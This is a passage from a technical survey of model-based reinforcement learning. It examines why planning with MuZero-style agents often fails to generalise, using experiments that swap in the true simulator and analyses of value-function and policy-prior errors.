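Averages over 16 games also hide cases where planning appears to hurt performance. In Fruitbot, MuZero scored 0.31 on unseen levels and the plain replica 0.69. Anand and colleagues attribute such failures to a poor model whose errors compound during planning, and the reconstruction loss did raise MuZero's score to 0.57. In Procgen's own maze game, MuZero scored 0.58 on training mazes and −0.25 on new ones, below the game's stated minimum. The replica did worse on both sets of mazes.

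To see what the model had learned, Anand and colleagues trained a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the screen. They compared MuZero with and without the reconstruction loss on two games, Chaser and Climber. The decoder for plain MuZero did not affect the agent's learning. In Chaser, plain MuZero's hidden state for the current moment contained the player's exact position, but its predictions several steps ahead lost it. With the reconstruction loss, the predicted states kept the exact position.

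The decoded pictures support the claim that the reconstruction loss makes the model more accurate, but they don't establish that this accuracy raised the scores. With reconstruction, MuZero's score on unseen levels rose from 0.42 to 0.76 in Climber but stayed at 0.24 in Chaser, although the decoded Chaser pictures had clearly improved. The contrastive loss, which never reproduces a screen, raised the Chaser score to 0.89. The reconstruction loss also raised the average score of the search-free replica by 0.09 and that of MuZero by 0.07, so its benefit does not depend on the agent planning with the improved model.

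### New tasks on the same robot arm

Procgen's levels differ in layout but not in rules. In Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, experimenters can also change the task, and therefore the reward, while keeping the same arm. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 of these tasks and tested them on tasks not seen in training.

| Training set | Agent | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks |
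|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | Q-learning replica | 85.2% | 6.8% |
| 10 tasks | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% |
| 45 tasks | Q-learning replica | 55.9% | 10.8% |
| 45 tasks | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% |

MuZero again leads, but it fails most of the time on new tasks. Reconstruction left its success rate almost unchanged, at 25.0 and 18.5 per cent, while the contrastive loss lowered it to 17.0 and 12.5 per cent. Training for another ten million frames on the new tasks greatly improved every agent, and after 45 training tasks the replica finished slightly ahead of plain MuZero, with 78.1 per cent against 76.7. In an easier test where only the goal position was new, both agents succeeded almost every time.

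Anand and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the weak transfer. The model's training data came from behaviour suited to the old tasks, and its features may mainly capture what mattered in those tasks. Even an agent that can predict how the arm moves must still learn what the new task rewards. If learning the new rewards is the main obstacle, better predictions of the arm's movement would not help much, because the search would still maximise rewards that no longer apply.

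### Newer evidence from changed mazes and boards

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that standard search does little for an agent whose value function and policy prior are out of date. But they also show that a different search procedure can sometimes overcome the outdated estimates, and that planners without a value function or policy prior can generalise well.

The most direct test comes from *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, in which Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero agents on an 8 by 8 maze with two walls, each with one gap. They then moved the gaps and ran the agents with their old networks. The search used the rules of the changed maze, so only the value function and the policy prior were wrong. When the two gaps swapped sides, standard AlphaZero did badly, and a larger search budget barely helped.

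The reason is how the search corrects a wrong value. Suppose the value function gives 0.60 to the square in front of a now-closed gap, and the actual route around is worth 0.30 (both figures are invented). Moving into the wall has no penalty and leaves the agent where it was, so the search gets the same 0.60 again, reduced only by the discount factor of 0.95. If each simulation adds one more bump against the wall, the average value of bumping falls below 0.30 only at the thirtieth simulation, so the search spends most of its budget on moves into the wall.

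Tamassia and Böhmer changed the planner so that it always follows the highest estimated value, keeps the useful part of the search tree from one move to the next, and prunes any action that leads back to a state already on the current path. With these changes, the same network reached near-optimal returns in all the altered mazes, even with small search budgets. Without the pruning, returns on the swapped mazes fell to about zero at every budget they tried. Ignoring the policy prior while keeping the rest of standard AlphaZero helped in some mazes, but returns stayed far below those of the modified planner.

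This result makes it harder to identify the faulty part. A new value function would presumably have fixed the agent, but a new planner with the old value function also fixed it. The mazes are also tiny and deterministic, and the pruning relies on recognising exactly when a state repeats. Tamassia and Böhmer say that continuous environments would need a tuned threshold for deciding when two states are the same.

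A similar mechanism appears in board games, but the gain is less impressive. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes networks whose policy prior rules out strong replies on unfamiliar boards because those replies were rare in training. The paper combines one frozen network with new search algorithms, some of which counteract this problem. The best algorithm was rated 508.91 and the standard formula 508.05, a difference about as large as the stated uncertainties (0.67 and 1.12).

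*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that search can lower performance even when the model is highly accurate. Naively adding search to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without it, made the agent worse. The paper attributes this to overestimated values, and its corrected version outperformed both model-free and model-based rivals. In text-based adventure games, *PriorZero* (2026) found that search was essential to an agent that combines a language model with a MuZero-style world model. The paper's explanation is that search produces better policy targets when rewards are sparse, which agrees with the role Hamrick and colleagues found for search in Sokoban. Neither result comes from a test on unseen levels.

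### Planning without a value function or policy prior

The strongest contrary evidence comes from agents of a different design. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a latent dynamics model on reward-free recordings of a point-like agent moving at random through mazes. To reach a goal, their planner samples action sequences at every step, predicts the hidden states each would produce, and picks the sequence whose predicted states stay closest to the goal's hidden state. They compared this planner with five model-free methods trained on the same recordings.

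All six methods solved a single fixed maze layout perfectly. On mazes with new wall layouts, the planner performed best and succeeded even after training on only five layouts, while the other methods failed. In a simpler two-room environment with plentiful good data, the planner did worse than the model-free methods, reaching the goal 79.6 per cent of the time compared with 86 to 100 per cent.

One plausible explanation is that this planner relies on fewer components that can fail on a new layout. It has no learned value function, and value functions generalise to new mazes less easily than transition models do. But the comparison is between whole methods with different training objectives, so it does not isolate the effect of the search. We also cannot measure the search's contribution by removing it, because the agent has no policy to fall back on. Evaluating the planner took about 100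 times as long as evaluating the model-free methods.

A planner of this type still needs a measure of closeness to the goal, and straight-line distance is misleading when a wall stands in the way. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) trained an adapter to correct the measure on one wall layout, then froze the adapter and tested it on four others. The corrected measure ranked positions by true walking distance better than the raw one in all 16 combinations of layout and goal. This result does not show whether an agent would reach the goal more often.

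Experimenters can still reduce the search in these agents and measure the loss. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) did so for published models on familiar tasks. With a fixed budget per plan, planning once instead of replanning lowered success in every comparison. A wider search raised success with the scoring function unchanged. On a block-pushing task, one large search of 9,000 action sequences succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time, against 36.1 per cent for repeated small searches totalling 1,920. In a point maze, the repeated small searches did better, at 89.6 against 77.1 per cent. The amount and timing of search therefore matter far more to these agents than to most of the MuZero agents, which can act from a well-trained policy prior without search.

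## Giving test-time search the real environment

Removing search shows how much planning adds to an agent's score, but not whether planning would add more with a more accurate model. To test that, an experimenter can let a trained agent's search query the game itself instead of the learned model. Hamrick and colleagues did this with their MuZero agents, on the tasks the agents had trained on and on unfamiliar mazes. In most cases the agents gained little.

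### How the search runs on the simulator

The substitute is a second copy of the game, which the program can save, restore and advance without affecting the agent's actual game. One decision in the maze then goes as follows:

1. The program saves the current state of the game at the root of the search tree. The encoder, the network that turns recent screens into a hidden state, processes the real screens as usual, and the agent computes its policy prior and value from that hidden state.
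2. Each simulation walks down the tree with the same scoring formula as before.
3. When the walk reaches an untried action, the program restores the saved game state at that point, takes the action in the simulator, and stores the true reward and the true next state.
4. The simulator draws the screen for the new state, and the encoder turns it into a hidden state.
5. The agent computes the policy prior and the value from this hidden state. The program adds the true rewards along the path to the learned value at the end, and updates the averages.
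6. After the last simulation, the agent chooses its action as usual.

The real environment replaces both the transition model and the reward predictor, since MuZero computes the two with one function. The encoder, the policy prior and the value function are still learned.

In an ordinary search, the encoder runs only once per decision because the transition model produces all the later hidden states. When the simulator replaces the transition model, the encoder has to run on every new state, because the value function and policy prior take only hidden states as input. In Hamrick and colleagues' Atari agents, the encoder has 13 residual blocks and the transition model has 5, so each simulation takes more computation even before counting the game itself.

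The encoder also needs history. In the original Atari version of MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. Encoding a state five imagined actions ahead therefore requires five simulated frames and 27 real ones, and the program must track these separately for each branch. For chess they gave it the last 100 positions so that the network could predict draws correctly.

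The experimenter must also decide how much of the simulator's information to pass on to the search. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to produce new positions, rule out illegal actions, and stop the search when the game ends. MuZero learns substitutes for all of these. Its search blocks illegal actions only at the root and can continue past the end of a game, relying on the network to keep predicting the same value. If the simulator also rules out illegal actions and stops the search when the game ends, the swap corrects more than errors in the predicted next state.

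With the simulator, every hidden state that the value function receives comes straight from the encoder. The value function was trained on such states, as well as on states that the transition model had unrolled up to five steps. The substitution-induced shift, meaning the change that a swap causes in the inputs to the untouched parts, is therefore probably small, although the search may still reach screens that were rare in training.

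### Results on the training tasks

Hamrick and colleagues had their frozen agents search with the simulator instead of the learned model on every task except Go. With 25, 125 and 625 simulations per move, the median gain was only about 2 points, on a scale where the same agent scores 100 with its learned model and usual search.

More search helped more reliably on the simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the score. This correlation is 1 when more search always goes with a higher score and −1 when it always goes with a lower one.

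| Task | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Hero | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |

These correlations indicate the direction of the effect but not its size, so a high correlation can accompany a tiny gain. In Sokoban, the agents already solved 96 per cent of puzzles with the learned model, so they could gain at most about 4 percentage points.

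The 2-point figure also comes from comparing agents that used different amounts of search. The baseline agents ran at most 50 simulations per move. At 625 simulations, agents with the learned model scored a median of 4.7 points below this baseline, while agents with the simulator scored about 2 points above it. Errors in the learned model therefore lowered scores by roughly 7 points at 625 simulations, though the exact number is uncertain because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Reporting only the comparison at 625 simulations would make the transition model look considerably worse than comparing against the usual search would.

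Ms. Pacman was the large exception. Its score more than doubled at 625 simulations, from a median of about 45,000 with the usual search.

### Information the agent could not have had

Hamrick and colleagues warn that the Ms. Pacman gain may overstate what a realistic model could achieve, because the simulator gives the search information that the agent cannot observe. When the player eats a power pill, the ghosts become edible for a limited time. The agent's encoder receives only four frames, which are not enough to predict when the ghosts will become dangerous again. The simulator tracks the time internally, so a search that uses it can determine whether a chase will end safely.

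As an invented example, suppose that reaching a ghost takes five steps and that, given the four frames the model sees, the ghost is equally likely to stay edible for any number of steps from 1 to 10. Catching it in time earns 200 points, and arriving too late loses a life worth 500. The best possible model based on the frames gives a 60 per cent chance of success, so the chase is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 500 = −80 points and the agent should stay away. With a search on the simulator, the agent can tell whether the ghost will stay edible long enough, so it chases only when it is safe and earns 120 points on average. No amount of training would let an agent match that average with a model that depends on those four frames.

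Whether a fact is hidden depends on the agent's memory as well as on the game. With 32 frames, an encoder's input might sometimes include the moment when the player ate the pill. An agent with a longer memory might therefore achieve some of the gain in Ms. Pacman, in which case the fault would lie in the encoder's input and not in the transition model.

A similar advantage appears in a toy task called Go-Right, where moves to the right are penalized and a prize lies at the end. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared ordinary Q-learning with an agent that also used a perfect model to compute its learning targets. Q-learning found a good policy of going right and repeatedly re-entering the prize location until the prize came. The agent with the perfect model learned better, and its access to the full state let it minimize penalized moves.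 The hidden information entered through training, so the agent would benefit even without searching at test time.

The ghosts in Minipacman move partly at random. If the program saves the game's random-number generator with the rest of the state, the search can find the ghosts' next moves in advance. Drawing fresh random numbers avoids this, but MuZero's search stores the result of each action the first time it tries it, so it would treat one random outcome as certain.

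A fairer substitute would receive only what the agent has observed. Before each simulation, the program could randomly draw hidden facts, such as how much longer the ghosts will stay edible, from the values consistent with the recent frames. The score would then show what a perfect model could achieve with the agent's own information. This is harder to build than a plain copy of the game, because the builder must work out which hidden states are consistent with the frames and how likely each one is.

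### Unfamiliar mazes

A perfect model should matter more off-distribution, where the learned model is more likely to be wrong. Hamrick and colleagues tested this with Minipacman agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes. They ran the agents on newly generated mazes and on the standard maze, with either the learned model or the simulator.

Besides having a different layout, the standard maze starts with one ghost and adds another every two levels, while the generated mazes start with two on average and usually add them faster. The researchers scaled the scores on each type of maze by the median score of agents trained and tested on that type, so 100 per cent means doing as well as a typical agent trained directly on those mazes.

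With the learned model, more search raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which they dropped sharply. The rank correlation between search and score was −0.54 on both types of maze. With the simulator, it was positive, at 0.25 on the generated mazes and 0.33 on the standard one. Agents trained on the fewest mazes gained the most from searching with the simulator.

Even so, scores with the simulator levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes. Search therefore recovered well under 100 per cent of the gap at every search budget, even though all its transitions and rewards were correct. In a statistical model of the simulator results, the number of training mazes accounted for about three times as much of the variation in scores as the number of simulations did. Agents trained on more mazes had better value functions and policy priors,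 which the simulator could not supply.

The discount factor helps to explain why the true rules didn't fix more. In Minipacman it is 0.97, so the learned value of the final state is still weighted by 0.97⁵, or 86 per cent, after five correct steps, and by 74 per cent after ten. A search only a few steps deep therefore relies mostly on the value function, which wasn't trained on the maze.

Scores with the simulator also began to fall at 3,125 simulations, 25 times the budget at which they began to fall with the learned model. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this decline to errors in the value function and the policy prior, the only learned estimates that still guide the search. Scores dropped much more drastically with a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior.

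The formula that guides the search shows how extra simulations can do harm by weakening the policy prior's protection against poor actions. Suppose a poor action has a prior of 1 per cent, and the leading action has a prior of 70 per cent and an average result of 0.5. Ignoring the random noise at the root, the search first tries the poor action after roughly 1,600 simulations. A search of 625 simulations therefore never tries it, but a search of 3,125 does, and must then rely on the value function's estimate for a state that the agent seldom reached in training. If that estimate is too high, much of the remaining search goes there.

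### Earlier comparisons with a perfect model

Researchers working on simulated robots were already planning with the true physics in 2018, mainly as a benchmark. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) used it to compare two planners without model errors affecting the results. Both planners evaluated 2,500 action sequences for the half-cheetah running robot. One drew them all at random, while the other, the cross-entropy method, drew them in five rounds of 500, sampling each later round close to the best sequences from the previous one. The cross-entropy method did significantly better with the same perfect model, so a score obtained with true physics also depends on the planner.

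In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of planner in an agent called PlaNet, which learns a model from camera images and has no value function or policy prior. PlaNet searches for the best sequence of 12 actions, takes the first one, and plans again. They also ran the planner on the true simulator and called the result an "estimated upper bound on performance". For comparison, they listed the scores of D4PG, a model-free method trained on images for 100 times as many episodes as PlaNet.

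| Task | PlaNet | Same planner, true simulator | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 821 | 850 | 862 |
| Reacher | 832 | 964 | 967 |
| Cheetah run | 662 | 656 | 524 |
| Finger spin | 700 | 825 | 985 |
| Cup catch | 930 | 993 | 980 |
| Walker walk | 951 | 994 | 968 |

D4PG beat the true-simulator planner, the supposed upper bound, on three of the six tasks, most clearly on finger spin. The true-simulator score therefore estimates how well this planner can do, and other agents can exceed it. With D4PG as the reference agent, planning with the true simulator closes (825 − 700) / (985 − 700), or 44 per cent, of PlaNet's gap on finger spin. The remaining 160 points can't come from model errors, because the planner had the true physics. The planner most likely loses them because it ignores everything that happens after the 12 actions it plans. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a learned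 value function to account for later rewards.

On cheetah run, PlaNet scored slightly higher than the planner with true physics. This may mean that the learned model was good enough, or that the planner was the main limit, so improving the model further would make no difference. The comparison also replaces several parts at once, because the true simulator supplied the state, transitions and rewards that PlaNet had to infer from images.

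Schrittwieser and colleagues later compared MuZero's search with that of AlphaZero, which has the exact rules of Go. Both programs had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero even when each had up to 10 seconds. This suggests that errors in MuZero's model did little harm in Go, even in searches 100 times longer than those in training. The comparison is not an oracle substitution, because the programs had trained separately, and it did not test unfamiliar boards or rules.

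In Atari, MuZero's scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that its model was less accurate there than in Go. They didn't test this by letting the Atari agents search with the real games. Later simulator experiments partly test the explanation on two of these games, using a different implementation. In Ms. Pacman, the correlation between search and score rose from −0.23 to 0.97, as the explanation predicts, though leaked information may account for some of the change. In Hero it rose only from −0.12 to 0.08, so something other than the transition model probably limited that agent.

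### A small gain and an inaccurate model

A small gain from giving search the real environment doesn't show that the learned model was accurate, because another part of the agent may cause the same bad decision. Suppose going left in a maze is truly worth 4 points and going right is worth 7. The transition model's mistakes add 4 points to the score for left, and the value function's mistakes add another 5, so left scores 13 and the agent goes left. With the true transitions, left scores 9, which is still more than 7, so the agent still goes left and the swap gains nothing.

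Direct studies of MuZero's learned model also find errors in it, even when the agent plays well. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined agents for two board games and three Atari games. It found that their predicted hidden states grew less accurate as the search looked further ahead, and it argues that the agents still played well because planning corrected for these errors. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that search usually relied more on the policy prior with the learned model than with the true one, so the prior may hide further errors.

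Replacing the maze agents' learned transitions and rewards with the simulator's raised their scores on new mazes, so errors in those two components caused some of the loss. Most of the loss remained, however, and could come from the value function, the policy prior, the encoder or the planner.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute the agent's failures mainly to the value function and the policy prior. They conclude that in difficult environments search achieves little without a good value function or policy prior to guide it, even when the model generalises perfectly. They add that if those parts did generalise, the agent might not need a model at all. Tamassia and Böhmer's altered-maze experiments limit the first conclusion, at least for small deterministic mazes, because a modified planner succeeded there with the true rules and outdated networks. How much a perfect model can help therefore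 depends on how well the planner works when its value estimates are wrong.

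## Testing the value function and the policy

A game can supply the true next state and reward but not a true value, because the value of a position depends on how the player continues from it. An experimenter who wants to replace the value function with ground truth therefore has to choose whose play to assume, and that choice can determine whether the value function looks like the faulty part.

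### Two meanings of the true value

The value of a policy in a state is the average discounted return of a player who follows that policy from there. The optimal value is the highest return that any policy could achieve. Suppose the Minipacman player stands at a junction. The corridor on the left has more food, but also a ghost that the agent usually runs into. (The figures are invented.)

| Action | Value under the agent's own policy | Optimal value |
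|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 7 |
| Right | 4 | 5 |

An estimate of 2 for going left is correct as the value under the agent's policy but 5 points too low as the optimal value. The agent goes right if it is given the true values of its policy and left if it is given the optimal values. Going left is the better choice only if the agent keeps using the optimal values on later moves, because its usual policy earns 2 in that corridor.

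MuZero's value function is trained on games the agent played with search, so it approximates the return of the agent with search, not the return of the policy prior alone. If a researcher changes the planner at test time, the agent plays differently, but its learned values still approximate the return under the old planner.

### What optimal values can hide

In a game without randomness, the optimal values satisfy

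v*(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ v*(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows action a. An agent that computes the bracket for every action and takes the highest therefore acts optimally, provided that it predicts the next reward and the next state correctly. It has no need to look further ahead, because v* already accounts for everything that happens later.

The optimal value function v* is a misleading substitute for the learned one because the result depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose the transition model is exact one step ahead, but by the fifth step it predicts that the player can pass through a wall into a corridor full of food. A planner that looks one step ahead with the optimal values scores left at 7 and right at 5, goes left, and recovers 100 per cent of the gap. A planner that looks five steps ahead with the same values might score the path through the wall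 at 9 and go right. The one-step experiment suggests that the value function caused the whole loss, while the five-step experiment suggests that better values don't help, even though the model's long predictions are equally wrong in both.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by keeping the agent's usual search depth and by repeating the test with the exact values of the agent's own policy. These values don't contain the solution to the game, but they are still useful, because an agent that looks one step ahead with them does at least as well as the policy they describe.

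Replacing the policy prior with an optimal policy hides even more of the errors in the other components. If the prior gives probability 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, the exploration term in MuZero's search formula is zero for every other action, so the search almost never tries them. The agent then plays well even if its transition model, reward predictor and value function are all poor. A more informative test would use a weaker prior, such as a policy retrained on the test mazes or equal probabilities for all actions.

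### Estimating true values in practice

The most direct way to estimate a policy's value at a given position is by Monte Carlo, which means saving the game there, letting the agent play on many times, and averaging the discounted returns. With a discount factor of 0.97, rewards more than 150 steps away have about 1 per cent of their original weight or less, so each playout can stop after 150 steps.

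This takes many playouts because returns are noisy. If returns from a position have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 playouts has a standard error of 1 point. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.4, which is too large to reliably separate the 2 and the 4 in the table. With 1,000 playouts for each action, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.45. The playouts also have to start from a real game position, so the method works best alongside a simulator, which provides one for every point in the search tree.

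Monte Carlo playouts by the agent measure only how well the agent itself plays, so they can't be used to find the optimal value. In small problems, researchers can compute the optimal value exactly. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) did this for eight problems, including grid worlds and simplified versions of two classic control tasks. The standard method starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly replaces the value of every state and action with the reward plus the discounted best value in the next state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, the discount factor. This method can't be used in a full-sized maze game, because a maze with 100 pieces of food has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of eaten food, before counting the positions of the player and the ghosts.

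For larger games, a much stronger program can approximate the true values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) labelled chess positions as won or lost by running the chess engine Stockfish to a depth of 20 moves, counting each player's moves separately. It compared these labels with Stockfish's evaluations of the same positions without lookahead. The evaluations of won and lost positions overlapped, especially for positions that arose from strong play. Nguyen and Ramanujan acknowledge that a deep search is not an ideal substitute for the true value.

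### A search guided only by the value function

Hamrick and colleagues tested the value function without computing any true values. For every task except Go, they gave their frozen agents the breadth-first search mentioned earlier, which works through the tree one level at a time, and ran it on both the learned model and the real game. On the real game, the only learned parts that guide the choice are the value function and the encoder that supplies its input.

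Performance collapsed on both, however much search was used. Hamrick and colleagues call the drop "catastrophic". Since the drop also happened on the real game, errors in the transition model can't be the main explanation.

Besides ignoring the policy prior, the breadth-first search differs from MuZero's tree search in two ways. It scores an action by the highest value found beneath it instead of the average, and it plays the highest-scoring action instead of favouring the one it tried most often.

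Sokoban helps to separate these changes. The game has five actions, so five simulations try each action exactly once, and each action's highest result is also its average. The agent is then only looking one step ahead with true transitions and rewards, yet it does substantially worse than the policy prior alone, which solves 85 per cent of puzzles.

This result holds whichever meaning of "true value" we use. With exact values for the prior, a one-step lookahead would do at least as well as the prior. With exact values for the searching agent, it would do at least as well as that agent, which solves about 97 per cent. With optimal values, it would play perfectly. The agent's value estimates must therefore be wrong by enough to change its choices.

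The evidence is weaker for tasks with many actions. The Humanoid task has 21 action dimensions with five settings each, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ combinations. A search of 625 simulations can try very few of these, so the agent may do badly because it never considers a good action.

### How the policy prior hides value errors

Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the value function and the policy prior. The value function learns mostly from positions the agent reaches, so it is least accurate after actions the agent rarely takes. In Sokoban, for example, pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. A well-trained agent seldom does this, so its value function is trained on few of the resulting positions.

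In the invented example below, moving left pushes a box into a corner.

| Action | Policy prior | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Down | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Left | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Right | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Stay | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Four of the five estimates are within 0.02 of the truth, but the breadth-first search picks left because the one bad estimate is the highest. MuZero's tree search chooses up instead. Ignoring the random noise at the root and the rescaling of values, it doesn't try left until roughly 650 simulations, and the Sokoban agent runs 25. A longer search would probably still choose up, because it would have tried that move hundreds of times before trying left.

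The bad estimate therefore doesn't show up in the agent's ordinary score. Whether it counts as a fault depends on the planner. It does no harm to a short tree search with a good prior, but it causes any planner that ignores the prior to fail. Hamrick and colleagues expect the same problem with random shooting, which draws action sequences at random, when rewards are rare and the planner has to rely on the value function.

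The prior protects the agent only where the prior is reliable. Go programs that search with the exact rules still lose to opponents trained to lead them into positions the programs misjudge.

### Why more search can lead to worse choices

A deeper search can reduce the effect of value errors because it replaces estimates with true rewards and brings the agent closer to the end of the game. But it also compares more estimates, and a planner that picks the highest tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose that every leaf of the search tree has the same true value and that each estimate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 5 estimates is too high by 1.2 on average, and the highest of 25 by 2.0.

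In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) gave trained Atari agents an exhaustive search on the exact game emulator. The agents were trained with Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning that has no separate policy and normally takes the action with the highest estimated value. In many games the search lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was largest when the search looked only one step ahead.

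In an example from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the ball is falling and the paddle should go left. The agent's estimates for the current screen also favour left. After one simulated step, however, the state that follows left has the lowest value of the four possible next states. That value is accurate, because the agent is about to lose. The states that follow the other actions have higher values only because the agent rarely visited such states in training and overestimates them, so the search chooses right.

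Such disagreements were common. The search and the original agent chose the same action in only 18 per cent of states in Breakout and 2 per cent in Frostbite. Hallak and colleagues modelled the effect by assuming that values have random noise of size σ₀ after the agent's usual action and a larger σ₁ after any other. With A actions and a search of depth d, the other actions gain an unfair advantage of about

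√(2 ln A) · (σ₁√d − σ₀√(d − 1)) − (σ₁ − σ₀)/2

before discounting. For d = 2, σ₀ = 1 and σ₁ = 2, this is 2.5 points with the four actions of Breakout and 3.9 with the 18 of Frostbite. An alternative that is truly 3 points worse than the usual action would, on average, look better in Frostbite but not in Breakout. Frostbite was in fact the game that suffered most. The model is crude, since it assumes that all alternatives are equally good and that the noise is normally distributed.

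Subtracting this advantage from the alternatives turned the loss into a gain. Scores rose with search depth, and at depth 4 they were more than double the original agent's. Hallak and colleagues tuned the strength of the correction, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. The value function and the emulator had not changed, so the original drop came from combining inaccurate values with a planner that treated them all as equally reliable. The altered-maze experiments of Tamassia and Böhmer led to a similar conclusion.

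Hallak and colleagues also trained agents from scratch with the search choosing their actions, so the value function learned from the states the search led to. These agents needed no correction. In three of the five games reported, the score rose with every increase in search depth. In Ms. Pacman, for example, it rose from 1,644 at depth 1 to 4,021 at depth 4.

MuZero's tree search is less prone to the problem but can still suffer from it. Hamrick and colleagues note that depth-limited tree search gives a result between those of the policy prior and breadth-first search, and approaches the breadth-first result as the number of simulations grows. This is consistent with the decline in Minipacman scores at 3,125 simulations on the real game.

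### Lookahead pathology without value errors

More search can hurt for reasons other than value errors. Researchers in the 1980s found artificial two-player games in which deeper search led to worse decisions, an effect known as lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for it in UCT, a standard form of Monte-Carlo tree search without a policy prior.

They generated games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. One setting, the critical rate, is the chance that a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. In one experiment they played 500 games for each combination of settings, with searches from 10 to 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more search made decisions worse whatever the other settings. At 0.9 it did so mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 the effect almost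 vanished.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that the effect can occur when the search knows the exact value of every position. Their formulas show why. For a game with two moves per turn and a critical rate of 1, the table gives the share of positions the searching player is winning after a good first move and after a bad one.

| Moves after the first | Good first move | Bad first move |
|---|---|---|
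| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |

The difference halves with each move. UCT averages the values of all the positions it has visited, and in a wide search most of these are deep in the tree, where the two shares are nearly equal. With a complete tree ten levels deep under each move, the averages would be only one percentage point apart, so visiting positions unevenly could reverse the decision.

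The proof requires an exploration constant of about 330 for a search of 100 iterations, whereas MuZero's is about 1.25, but the effect appeared in the experiments at much lower constants. It still seems to be rare in real games, although Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates above 0.9 in 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled. Their games also have two players, unlike Minipacman. A score that falls with more search on a perfect simulator is therefore evidence of value errors but not proof, because the way the planner combines values can also cause the fall.

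### Separating value learning from the policy

The experiments so far test a value function after training. Fu and colleagues studied why value functions go wrong during training, using small problems with known answers. Their agents had no separate policy and always took the action with the highest estimated value, so a poor policy could not cause the errors. They began with a version of Q-learning that used the true rules and updated every state at once, then replaced this information with sampled experience until the method resembled ordinary deep Q-learning.

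Even with perfect information, small networks learned poor values. To test whether the networks were too small to represent the optimal values, Fu and colleagues fitted each one to those values directly. This fit was often much better than what Q-learning reached with the same network, so much of the error came from the learning procedure, which trains a network on its own earlier estimates. Large networks reduced both this error and the error due to limited size. With sampled experience, overfitting became a serious source of error, although large networks still did best.

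The best training data also depended on which components the experimenters had replaced with ground truth. With perfect information, giving equal weight to all states and actions was among the best choices. With sampled experience and a network of two 16-unit layers, equal weighting scored 0.19 on a scale where an optimal policy scores 1, while training on the states and actions of the agent's current policy scored 0.45. A conclusion from an experiment with perfect components may therefore not hold when the agent has to learn them.

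Fu and colleagues' method works only for small problems. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) studies the value function and the policy separately in larger ones. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. Park and colleagues used methods that first train a value function and then derive a policy from it, so they could vary the amount of data for each step independently. They combined three ways of learning values with three ways of deriving a policy, in eight environments.

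The method for deriving the policy often mattered more than the method for learning values. One common method copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. Another adjusts the policy directly towards high-value actions, with a penalty for straying from the recordings. The direct method matched or beat weighted copying in 15 of 16 settings. On a running task with one kind of value function, it scored 131 against 78. Both used the same value-learning method, so the difference came from how well each policy used the values.

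Whether policy values or optimal values worked better depended on the task. On the running task, value functions that estimate the return of the recorded behaviour gave a score of 131 with the direct method, while those that estimate the optimal return gave 101. In a maze task, the scores were 0 and 17, respectively. Policy values probably did worse in the maze because the recorded behaviour rarely reached the goal, so its true values contained little useful information.

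Park and colleagues conclude that the policy often fails on new states at test time, even when it is close to optimal on states like those in the recordings. Performance rose when they improved the policy during the test, using the frozen value function as a guide. In Sokoban, by contrast, the value function was less reliable than the policy. Both results can hold because the offline methods keep the policy close to recorded actions, so they mostly use values where the value function has data. The breadth-first search used in Sokoban has no such restriction.

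### The mismatch in TD-MPC agents

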